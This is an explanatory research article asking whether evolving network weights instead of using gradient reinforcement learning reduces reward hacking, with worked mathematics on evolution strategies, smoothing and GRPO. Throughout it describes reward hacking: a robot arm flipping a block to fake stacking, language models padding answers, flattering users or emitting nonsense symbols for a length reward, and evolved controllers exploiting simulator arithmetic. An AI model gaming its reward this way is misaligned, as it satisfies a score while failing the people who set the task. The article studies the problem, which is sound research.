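# Does Evolving a Neural Network's Weights Reduce Reward Hacking?

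## What are reward hacking and weight evolution, and why connect them?

Neuroevolution methods train a neural network by making random changes to its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), scoring the changed networks on a task, and building on the changes that scored well. They don't use backpropagation, the procedure that most training uses to work out how each weight affected the result. Reward hacking occurs when a network learns to score well on the reward as written but fails to do what its designers wanted. It can happen whenever a score drives training.

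Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a network from rewards, has long been known to produce reward hacking, and it is now a routine stage in training large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained such models by evolution instead and reported less reward hacking. If their result holds generally, changing the training algorithm would ease a problem that many researchers attribute to the reward itself.

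### A reward and how it fails

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, since stacking the block lifts that face off the table. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which also raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking it.

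In this example, the *true objective* is what the designers wanted, a red block on top of a blue one. The height measurement is the *proxy*, the score that training optimises. This score is called reward in reinforcement learning and fitness in evolution. Flipping the block is an *exploit*, a behaviour that raises the score without doing the task. The network that controls the arm is the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into actions. Some authors call reward hacking "specification gaming".

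A flawed proxy can still be reasonable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that some base policy produces. They say hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. When a robot arm moves blocks in ordinary ways, a block whose bottom face is high has usually been lifted. The correlation breaks only once training reaches behaviour the designers didn't anticipate. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first. In the later stage, called *overoptimisation*, the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

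The true objective is harder to specify for a language model than for a task like stacking blocks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the proxies in use: a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer), the judgement of another AI model, or a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code. Each reduces an aim with many parts to one number, and each can be exploited. Models have learned to pad their answers, agree with the user, and invent plausible reasoning to support a guessed result.

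### Gradient reinforcement learning

The rival to evolution throughout is gradient reinforcement learning, or gradient RL. It repeats three steps:

1. The policy assigns a probability to each action open to it, and the training program samples actions from those probabilities. For a language model an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.
2. The program scores the result, either along the way or, as is common with language models, once at the end.
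3. Backpropagation computes how each weight influences the probabilities of the actions taken. The program then shifts the weights so that actions which led to good scores become more probable and actions which led to bad scores become less so.

"Good" and "bad" need a point of comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that second network, often as large as the policy itself. For each question it samples a group of answers and compares them with one another. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

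$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token of the answer gets that same advantage. Suppose a group of four contains one correct answer, with reward 1, and three wrong ones, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the first and lowers the others. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by moving a token's probability away from its old value.

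Many runs add a restraint on the total change. A *KL penalty* subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. With $\tilde r$ for the proxy, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

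where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The purpose is to limit overoptimisation, and the work of Laidlaw and colleagues explains why it can: the proxy tracks the true reward on behaviour like the base policy's, so the penalty keeps training in the region where the proxy deserves some trust. They prove that a penalty of this general kind can put a floor under the change in true reward, although their theory favours a different measure of distance, taken over the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions.

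The strength of the KL penalty varies widely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the KL term as part of the standard GRPO implementation. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and sampled 16 answers per question. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift more than it limited how far the policy could go. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the term. An experiment labeled "GRPO" may therefore have no KL penalty, and the result of a comparison with evolution may depend on whether it has one.

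DeepSeek also did not rely on the penalty to prevent hacking. Its researchers had seen policies trained at large scale exploit neural reward models, so they used rule-based checks of the answer for reasoning tasks. They used a reward model for human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure to it could lead to reward hacking.

### Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

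An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one central set of weights, $\theta$. In each round it makes $n$ copies of this centre and adds a different random vector $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to each, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$, the *noise scale*, is the standard deviation of the change made to each weight. It runs every copy on the task and records a single total score, $F_i$. Then it moves the centre:

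$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. It throws the copies away and begins again from the new centre. This is the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used, and they drew the noise in mirrored pairs, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If the copy at $+\varepsilon$ scores 10 and the copy at $-\varepsilon$ scores 4, the sum comes to $6\varepsilon$ and the centre moves towards the better copy. If both score 10, the terms cancel and it stays put.

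Over many copies, this procedure raises the average score of networks scattered randomly around the centre, $\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)$. That average is the *smoothed objective*, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original score. Gradient RL also averages, but over actions sampled randomly from one set of weights. OpenAI's 2017 post of the same title describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. Both methods seek a high expected reward, so both put optimisation pressure on any flaw in that reward.

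In the language-model experiments, Qiu and colleagues made each perturbed copy always pick its most probable next token, so that scores differed only because the weights did. They used 30 copies per round on models with up to eight billion weights, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on networks with at most a few million weights.

A genetic algorithm (GA) maintains a population of separate networks, with no central one, and lets the best of them reproduce. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately simple GA with a population of about 1,000. They scored every network and kept the top few as parents. They made each member of the next generation by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding Gaussian noise to its weights, except for one unmodified copy of the best network so far, a practice known as elitism. Because a high score can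 be luck, they chose that network by running the top ten candidates for 30 extra episodes each and taking the one with the best average. Many GAs also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents, but Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity. Qian and Yu (2021), in *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook case of crossover, in which two strings of bits swap everything to the right of a random point.

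The two methods use scores differently. In ES, each perturbed network contributes one term to a weighted average and is then discarded. Training returns the centre, which may resemble none of the perturbed copies used to update it. A GA instead returns one of the networks that competed, selected for its own score.

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed evolution strategies in Germany from the early 1960s, and Rechenberg's group applied them to engineering problems such as the shape of wings. John Holland set out the genetic algorithm in 1975. Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, evolved a network to classify sonar images and got better results than with backpropagation. Larger-scale experiments revived interest in both methods in 2017. Salimans and colleagues spread the copies across 1,440 processor cores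 and taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. Their ES beat the published scores of A3C, a gradient RL method, on 23 of 51 Atari video games and fell short on the other 28. Such and colleagues then evolved networks of more than four million weights with their GA and found it roughly level with ES and two gradient-trained rivals across 13 Atari games. Many researchers had assumed that an algorithm this simple would fail on networks that large.

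### Three claims that need separate evidence

Even if evolution does not use the reward gradient, it wouldn't necessarily find fewer exploits in practice, and finding fewer exploits would not by itself make it safe to use under a flawed proxy. These three claims are easy to confuse.

Whether evolution uses the reward gradient depends on which gradient is meant. Neither ES nor a GA backpropagates, but Such and colleagues call only the GA "gradient-free". They class ES as gradient-based because its weighted average approximates the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. They also point out that gradient RL uses the reward's value without differentiating through the reward function. The lack of reward derivatives therefore does not by itself distinguish evolution from gradient RL.

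Only experiments can show how many exploits a method finds. The report on language models was favourable, but *Back to Basics* (2018), for example, found that ES learned to exploit the environment in some Atari games. Any comparison must also account for how well each method optimises. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. A method that hacks less only because it raises the proxy less has not been shown to resist hacking. A more informative test is to train both methods to the same proxy score and then measure the true objective.

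Safety under a flawed proxy is a much stronger claim, since it has to cover exploits that nobody has seen yet. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The Lego reward meets that condition. A policy that flips the block every time gets more reward than one that stacks it properly on half its attempts and otherwise leaves it on the table, though the designers would much rather have the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable when the set of policies includes every one that chooses its actions at random with some set of probabilities. Leaving aside constant rewards, a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The definition doesn't depend on how training searches for a policy, so replacing backpropagation with evolution can't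 make a hackable proxy unhackable. It can change the chance that training arrives at the worse policy, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe in some probabilistic sense, or under limited optimisation.

The answers may also differ between ES and genetic algorithms. Suppose one network in a population of 1,000 happens to perform an exploit and gets the top score. A GA with elitism copies that network unchanged into the next generation and also produces offspring from it. ES combines its perturbation with 999 others, so the new centre may not perform the exploit, particularly if the program replaces raw scores with ranks, as Salimans and colleagues did to remove the influence of outliers. If most of the neighbouring networks also perform the exploit, the average score rises, and ES moves towards the exploit as a GA would.

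## Does evolving weights really avoid following the reward gradient?

An evolution strategy doesn't use backpropagation, but on average it still follows the gradient of a smoothed version of its objective. Some simpler methods, which mutate a network's weights and keep the changes that help, also follow the gradient when the mutations are small. If these methods hack rewards less often than gradient RL, the reason can't simply be that they don't follow the gradient. The proofs don't cover genetic algorithms with large mutations or crossover.

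### What gradient reinforcement learning differentiates

Gradient RL differentiates the policy's action probabilities, not the reward, which it only samples. The reward usually can't be differentiated, because a game score, a unit test or a human rating supplies a number without a formula.

Salimans and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(a;\theta)\right]$$

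where $a$ is a sequence of actions, $R(a)$ its reward and $p(a;\theta)$ its probability under the weights $\theta$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p(a;\theta)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make those actions more probable. Backpropagation computes it, and the reward only multiplies it.

The Lego arm shows how this leads to an exploit. Suppose one weight $\theta$ decides how often the arm flips the red block instead of trying to stack it, with a flip probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward is 1 if the bottom face ends up high and 0 otherwise. Flipping always earns 1, while stacking attempts succeed half the time, earning 0.5 on average. At $\theta = 0$ the arm flips in half of its trials, and the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for flipping and −0.5 for stacking. A flip contributes $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ to the estimate, and a stacking attempt contributes $0.5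 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$ on average. The mean is 0.125, so the update raises $\theta$ and the arm flips more often, even though the calculation never differentiates the height of the block.

Evolution drops backpropagation, and with it the step that connects a reward to particular actions, but it still compares scores and moves the weights towards higher ones. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO and ES as two ways to raise the same expected reward. They note that both standardise their rewards, GRPO within a group of answers and ES within a population of perturbed models.

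Even though GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, backpropagation computes how each weight affected each token's probability, whereas ES uses only the total score of a whole run. Salimans and colleagues show that, without corrections such as discounting later rewards, the variance of gradient RL's gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions. The corresponding term for ES doesn't depend on the number of actions. They conclude that ES is attractive for long tasks in which actions have lasting effects and a network can't easily predict the eventual score. A less noisy estimate may help training find either a good solution or an exploit sooner.

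### How an evolution strategy estimates a gradient

ES applies the same identity to random weights instead of random actions. Let $f(x)$ be the score of a network with weights $x$, and draw $x = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ from a Gaussian centred on $\theta$. The derivation has three steps:

1. The average score is $\int f(x)\,p(x;\theta)\,dx$. Moving the centre changes how often each $x$ comes up, but the score of a given $x$ stays the same. Only $p$ needs differentiating.
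2. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, the gradient of the average is $\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\right]$.
3. For a Gaussian, $\log p$ equals $-\|x-\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which is $\varepsilon/\sigma$.

Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

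The left side is the gradient of the smoothed objective. Replacing the expectation on the right with an average over $n$ perturbed copies gives the ES update. *Back to Basics* derives the update the same way and describes OpenAI's version of ES as equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm, the family that gradient RL belongs to.

Suppose a network has one weight, $x$, and its score is $f(x) = 2x$, which has a slope of 2 everywhere. The search starts at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ and the mirrored pair $\varepsilon = \pm 1$. The copy at +0.1 scores 0.2 and the copy at −0.1 scores −0.2. Multiplying each score by its $\varepsilon$ gives 0.2 both times, so the average is 0.2. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives 2, which is the true slope, without differentiating $f$. With Gaussian draws, the estimate would vary between samples, but its mean would still be 2.

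ES also finds the slope towards the Lego exploit. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the copy at $\theta = 0.1$ flips the block in 52.5% of trials and earns 0.7625 on average, while the copy at $\theta = -0.1$ flips it in 47.5% and earns 0.7375. Half the difference in average reward, divided by 0.1, gives a slope of 0.125, which matches the figure from gradient RL.

The two methods can differ when the score has jumps. Let $f(x)$ be 1 when $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, like a test that a program passes or fails, and start at $x = -0.05$. The slope there is zero. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a pair of perturbed copies might land at +0.05, which passes, and −0.15, which fails, giving a slope estimate of 5. The average estimate over Gaussian noise is about 3.5. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that the smoothed objective has a derivative even if $f$ is discontinuous,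 because the Gaussian density is smooth. They call ES a *zeroth-order* method, meaning that it uses the score's values but not its derivatives.

The language-model experiments of Qiu and colleagues produce scores like this. Without random sampling of tokens, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer, and hence the score, unchanged. The unsmoothed score is therefore a series of flat steps with no useful gradient. ES can still follow the gradient of the smoothed objective because some perturbations are large enough to cross from one step to another. Gradient RL also smooths the score, by sampling actions. Whether smoothing over weights steers training away from exploits depends on the noise scale and on how much of the surrounding weight space each exploit occupies.

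### How close the estimate comes to the true gradient

The method of *finite differences* estimates a slope without calculus by nudging the weights, measuring how much the score changes, and dividing that change by the length of the nudge. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that ES becomes equivalent to this method, except in the length of its steps, as the numbers of weights and perturbations grow.

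Two differences between ES and finite differences have to disappear for the methods to match. First, finite differences correct for the length of each perturbation, and ES doesn't. This hardly matters in high dimensions, because Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. For $n$ weights, the average length is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. With a million weights and $\sigma = 0.02$, the average is about 20 and the standard deviation about 0.014. Second, finite differences subtract the score of the unperturbed network. Leaving that score in adds random noise to the ES estimate. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbations, and using mirrored pairs of perturbations cancels it completely.

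The result does not guarantee that either method finds the true gradient. To find it, $\sigma$ must be small enough that the score is nearly linear over the whole length of a perturbation, which in a large network is far greater than $\sigma$. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022) states that the ES formula is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient at any $\sigma$, while finite differences give a biased estimate of the true gradient, with a bias that disappears as the perturbations shrink.

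Raisbeck and colleagues inferred that ES may have succeeded in 2017 by approximating the ordinary gradient, without any special benefit from optimising a cloud of networks. They thought ES was unlikely to work with a $\sigma$ too large for that approximation. Later experiments on language models count against this opinion, because ES trained those models on scores whose unsmoothed gradient is zero almost everywhere. The experiments don't affect the equivalence between ES and finite differences, because finite differences taken over large nudges would also step across the jumps in the score.

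Sarkar and colleagues work out how fast $\sigma$ must shrink as the number of weights, $d$, grows. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, the ES update converges to the true gradient, provided the score is smooth in a small region around the centre. The score may have jumps elsewhere. If $\sigma$ shrinks exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, the update can keep a contribution from the curve's higher derivatives. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even for some smooth scores. The error comes from smoothing. For example, the smoothed slope of $f(x) = x^3$ is $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$, so at $x = 0$ the ES estimate is $3\sigma^2$, while the true slope is zero. In a network with $d$ weights, errors of this sort can reach the order of $\sigma^2 d$. However, these results describe a limit, so they don't show how closely one training run on one model follows the gradient.

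Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a language model with about four billion weights on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. They used ES with 30 perturbations per round, and separately GRPO with no KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 rounds of ES, and to 74.5% with GRPO. But ES moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction nearly at right angles to GRPO's.

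Their theory divides the ES update into a signal, which behaves like gradient ascent, and random noise in every direction. Where a direction has no effect on the reward, nothing corrects the noise, and it builds up as a random walk. After $T$ rounds with step size $\alpha$ and $N$ perturbations, the expected squared distance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $T = 100$, $d \approx 4\times10^9$ and $N = 30$), the formula predicts a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. If the reward changes linearly with the weights, less than one part in 100 million of the squared distance moved in each round lies along the gradient.

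The accuracy figures suggest that ES does rely on the gradient to learn. Nearly all of the movement is noise that barely changes the reward, and the learning comes from the tiny component along the gradient. Consistent with this, Ba and colleagues found that keeping only the larger weight changes made by ES preserved its gains on the trained task.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes that direct ES is ineffective and unstable at the scale of language models, because a random perturbation in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any useful direction, and populations don't grow nearly as fast as models do. The claim that it is ineffective is hard to reconcile with the Countdown result. Salimans and colleagues had already argued that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on how many directions affect the score. For example, duplicating every input in a linear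 regression doubles the number of parameters but doesn't make the problem harder.

The signal raises the smoothed score whether the higher score comes from honest work or from an exploit. The noise doesn't inherently favour honest solutions either, although such a large drift could change a model's behaviour in other ways.

### Mutating a single network

Evolution strategies combine many perturbed copies, and one might suspect that the averaging is what recovers the gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that a single network is enough. They work with a loss $U$, which can be the score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Their procedure repeats three steps:

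1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight.
2. Measure the change in loss, $\Delta U$.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, and otherwise go back to the old weights.

This acceptance rule, the Metropolis rule, comes from simulations in physics. The constant $\beta$ sets how strict it is. For small mutations, Whitelam and colleagues prove that the weights change over time as

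$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{Gaussian noise}$$

Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. The search follows the gradient because of the mutations it rejects. When $\sigma$ is small, about half of all mutations raise the loss, and the more a mutation raises it, the more likely the rule is to reject that mutation, so the accepted mutations lower the loss on average.

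The earlier example, $f(x) = 2x$, becomes a loss of $-2x$. Set $\beta = 1$ and let the mutations be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. The rule always accepts +0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.2. It accepts −0.1 with probability $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. The average move is $0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.82$, or about 0.009, close to the formula's prediction of 0.01. Smaller mutations would reduce the difference.

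If $\beta$ is infinite, the rule accepts only mutations that don't increase the loss. The drift then becomes

$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

which Whitelam and colleagues identify with *clipped gradient descent*, a variant that limits the size of each step. The direction is still downhill, but the length of the step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. In the example, the rule accepts +0.1 and rejects −0.1 whether the slope is 2 or 200.

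They checked the result on networks small enough to follow weight by weight. The smallest had 90 weights and learned to reproduce a sine curve, accepting only mutations that didn't make the fit worse. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. They then trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. Agreement was rougher in a test with $\beta = 1{,}000$, where single runs looked little like gradient descent, although their average still followed it.

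Whitelam and colleagues say that where the correspondence holds, the two methods converge similarly and produce networks that generalise similarly. If so, both methods should also learn the same exploits. The simulations don't test this directly, because fitting a sine curve offers nothing to exploit. The proof also assumes that the weights fully determine the loss, but in a game or on a robot, the same network's score may vary from one trial to the next. And developers deploy the network from one run, which can differ from the average over many runs.

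### Where the correspondence ends

The proof by Whitelam and colleagues does not cover large mutations, populations whose members influence one another, or mutations that alter the network's structure. In their simulations, when they raised the deeper network's mutation scale to 1,000 times the value that had given close agreement with gradient descent, evolution no longer matched it. They describe a range in which mutations are too large to imitate gradient descent but the network can still learn. Above that range, it cannot learn in any reasonable time.

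Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, extend the argument to searches that try many mutations and keep the best. As the number of mutations tends to infinity and their size to zero, the chosen mutation converges on the gradient step if the surface is smooth and its slope isn't zero. They count the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues among these searches because it never blends the weights of different networks, and they exclude genetic algorithms with crossover because those do. They also exclude ES, although the Gaussian identity already connects it to a gradient.

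An infinite population is a demanding condition. In a network with only 100 weights, about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of the gradient, by Kucharavy and colleagues' formula. At Such and colleagues' scale of 1,000 mutations to four million weights, the best mutation on a straight slope would move the network about 3.2σ along the gradient, out of a total mutation length of about 2,000σ. Selection would still favour the uphill part of the mutation, as in ES, but the rest would be noise.

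The results from Such and colleagues also suggest that the algorithm sometimes wasn't following the reward gradient. On the Atari games Skiing and Venture, the typical run overtook the final score of DQN, a method trained by backpropagation, after a single generation. A search that succeeds this early has found a good network by sampling widely, and the local gradient has had little chance to guide it. Purely random search also beat DQN on 3 of the 13 games and beat ES on 3.

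Crossover departs further from the gradient, because a child that takes some weights from each of two parents may lie far from both, where the slope at either parent predicts little about its score. Averaging is a milder form of recombination. The older, "canonical" ES tested in *Back to Basics* ranks 798 perturbed networks and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best 50. It doesn't use the score-weighted gradient estimate, but over 24 pairs of Atari runs it did significantly better than OpenAI's ES in 9 and worse in 7, so good performance evidently doesn't require that estimate. The choice of selection rule can also change which behaviours survive.

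"Gradient-free" accurately describes how ES computes its update, but ES still follows the gradient of its smoothed objective. The same is true of a single network under the Metropolis rule when mutations are small, and of best-of-many selection in its idealised limit. A genetic algorithm with large mutations, crossover or an interacting population can be gradient-free in the stronger sense that its path need not resemble gradient ascent. It still selects for the score, which is enough for it to find exploits. Whitelam, Casert and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark control problems in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics*, evolved populations of 50 networks by mutating the best 10 and keeping the top one unchanged. One task was to drag a simulated particle to a new position with as little work as possible; the theoretical minimum is about 2.91 units. Some runs moved the trap in spikes so sharp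 that the simulator's arithmetic broke down and produced values well below that minimum.

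## Why might noise in the weights steer training away from exploits?

An evolution strategy (ES) moves towards weights whose perturbed neighbours score well on average. An exploit that works only at precisely tuned weights adds little to that average, so ES may never converge on it. A separate argument is that gradient RL picks each token at random, which creates many chances to find an exploit, whereas the language-model version of ES always takes the most probable token. Both arguments hold for some exploits, but neither offers protection against an exploit that tolerates noise as well as honest behaviour does, and no published experiment appears to have compared the two directly.

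### Averaging over a cloud of weights

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that ES does not merely approximate the ordinary gradient, because when the noise scale σ is large, the smoothed objective can lead training somewhere the ordinary gradient would not. The ES they studied keeps σ fixed, so it can't reduce the spread of its perturbed networks to fit into a narrow region. Suppose two routes through weight space offer the same rise in score, but one is narrow, meaning it requires precise weights. If the spread is wide enough, most of the perturbed networks miss the narrow route, and ES can make progress only along the other.

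They illustrated this with landscapes in which just two numbers determine the score, and compared ES with finite differences over tiny nudges.

The Donut landscape is a smooth hill with a crater at the summit, where the score is zero. With σ = 0.002, ES settled on the crater's rim, much as finite differences did. With σ = 0.04, it stayed further back, so that the edge of its cloud of samples avoided the crater. With σ = 0.16, it settled in the middle of the crater, because the cloud was wide enough to cover the high ground on all sides. ES returns the centre of the cloud, which in this case scored zero, so a good average over the cloud doesn't guarantee a good network.

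In the Narrowing Path landscape, the score rises along a ridge that steadily narrows. Finite differences followed the ridge to its end. ES with σ = 0.12 stalled partway because going further would have pushed too many of its perturbed samples off the sides, and smaller values of σ got further. Stalling would be useful if an exploit lay at the far end, but it would also keep ES from reaching an honest solution there.

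Fleeting Peaks comes closest to what advocates of ES hope for. A series of small local peaks interrupts a long rise towards the best region. Finite differences and ES with σ = 0.002 each got stuck on one of these peaks. ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them all, because each contributed little to the average. It would have passed over exploits in the same way if they were small peaks like these.

In Gradient Gap, a stretch of zero score interrupts the slope. Finite differences stopped at the edge, where there was no slope to follow. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed because some of its copies landed on the far side and scored well. When Lehman and colleagues removed the high ground beyond the gap, ES stayed where it was. Adding momentum, which keeps a search moving in its previous direction, also got finite differences across the gap, but it carried them into the empty region even when nothing lay beyond.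 The ability to cross gaps could help or harm when rewards are flawed, because widely spread copies can also find an exploit that a search with tiny steps would never have reached.

### What the walking test measured

Lehman and colleagues then looked for the same effect in larger networks. They trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using three methods: ES, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a gradient RL method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They took ten networks from each method, each scoring about 6,000.

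The researchers measured each network's average score over 1,000 trials, made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of it, and ran each copy for 100 trials. They divided the median copy's score by the original's, so a result of 0.5 means that the typical copy scored half as much as the original.

With weight noise of σ = 0.02, the scale used in ES training, the ES networks kept significantly more of their score than networks trained with TRPO or the GA. Salimans and colleagues had chosen that σ for performance, so the tolerance to noise was a by-product.

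The GA is an important control because it mutates networks with the same kind of Gaussian noise as ES but selects each network for its own score. Its networks were less robust than TRPO's, even though TRPO never perturbs weights at random. This was true even when Lehman and colleagues perturbed the GA's networks with σ = 0.00224, the size of the GA's own mutations and about a ninth of the noise they applied to TRPO's networks. They had kept the mutations that small because larger ones destabilised the GA.

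Random changes to the weights are therefore not enough to produce robust networks. ES produces them by averaging over a wide cloud of perturbed weights, so the smoothing argument applies to ES with a large σ and not to genetic search in general. Lehman and colleagues note that a GA can still favour robust networks indirectly when mutation rates are high and the algorithm lacks elitism. A network on a sharp peak then leaves mostly poor offspring, and its descendants can lose out to those of a network on a lower but flatter peak.

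Qiu and colleagues cite Lehman and colleagues' work to support their statement that ES is inherently less susceptible to reward hacking. However, Lehman and colleagues measured how well walking networks tolerate noise in their weights. They didn't test for exploits, and they left open whether this tolerance brings any other kind of robustness. Applying their result to reward hacking requires a further premise, which Qiu and colleagues state, that a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions near it.

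### How narrow an exploit has to be

A simple model shows what that premise requires. Let a solution be a Gaussian peak in weight space with height $H$ and width $s$, so that the score at distance $r$ from its summit is $He^{-r^2/2s^2}$. Averaging over noise of scale $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions lowers the summit to

$$H\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

In a two-dimensional example, an honest solution has $H=1$ and $s=1$, and an exploit has $H=10$ and $s=0.1$. The exploit scores ten times as much but needs weights ten times as precise. The smoothed heights are $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for the honest peak and $0.1/(0.01+\sigma^2)$ for the exploit. The table adds a second exploit with the same height as the first but a width of 1.

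| Noise scale σ | Honest peak | Narrow exploit | Wide exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 9.90 |
| 0.316 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.00 |

The narrow exploit has a higher smoothed peak than the honest solution only when σ is below about 0.316. The wide exploit has a higher smoothed peak than the honest solution at every σ because noise lowers both peaks by the same factor.

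Smoothing can also favor an exploit. Suppose the honest solution is the delicate one, with $H=1$ and $s=0.1$, and the exploit earns half as much but has a width of 1. Without noise, the honest solution scores higher even on the proxy. Once σ exceeds about 0.10, the exploit has the higher smoothed peak.

Real networks have many more dimensions, which makes smoothing more powerful. If the exploit in the table were narrow in 200 directions instead of two, and the honest peak still had width 1 in all of them, the crossover would fall from 0.316 to about 0.015. Only directions in which the peaks differ in width contribute to this, so weights that affect neither solution don't change the crossover.

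The formula compares the tops of the two peaks, but ES climbs from wherever it starts and may reach the lower peak because it is nearer. Noise also spreads each peak over a wider area, so ES can detect the slope leading up to an exploit from further away, as it did across the gap in Lehman and colleagues' landscape.

### Random tokens and rare exploits

Qiu and colleagues also attribute reward hacking to the way gradient RL explores. It samples every token, so a long answer contains hundreds of random choices, and any of them might produce something that scores higher than it should. When they rewarded a model for short answers, it sometimes learned to output nonsensical symbols under GRPO, and they suggest that token sampling made this more likely.

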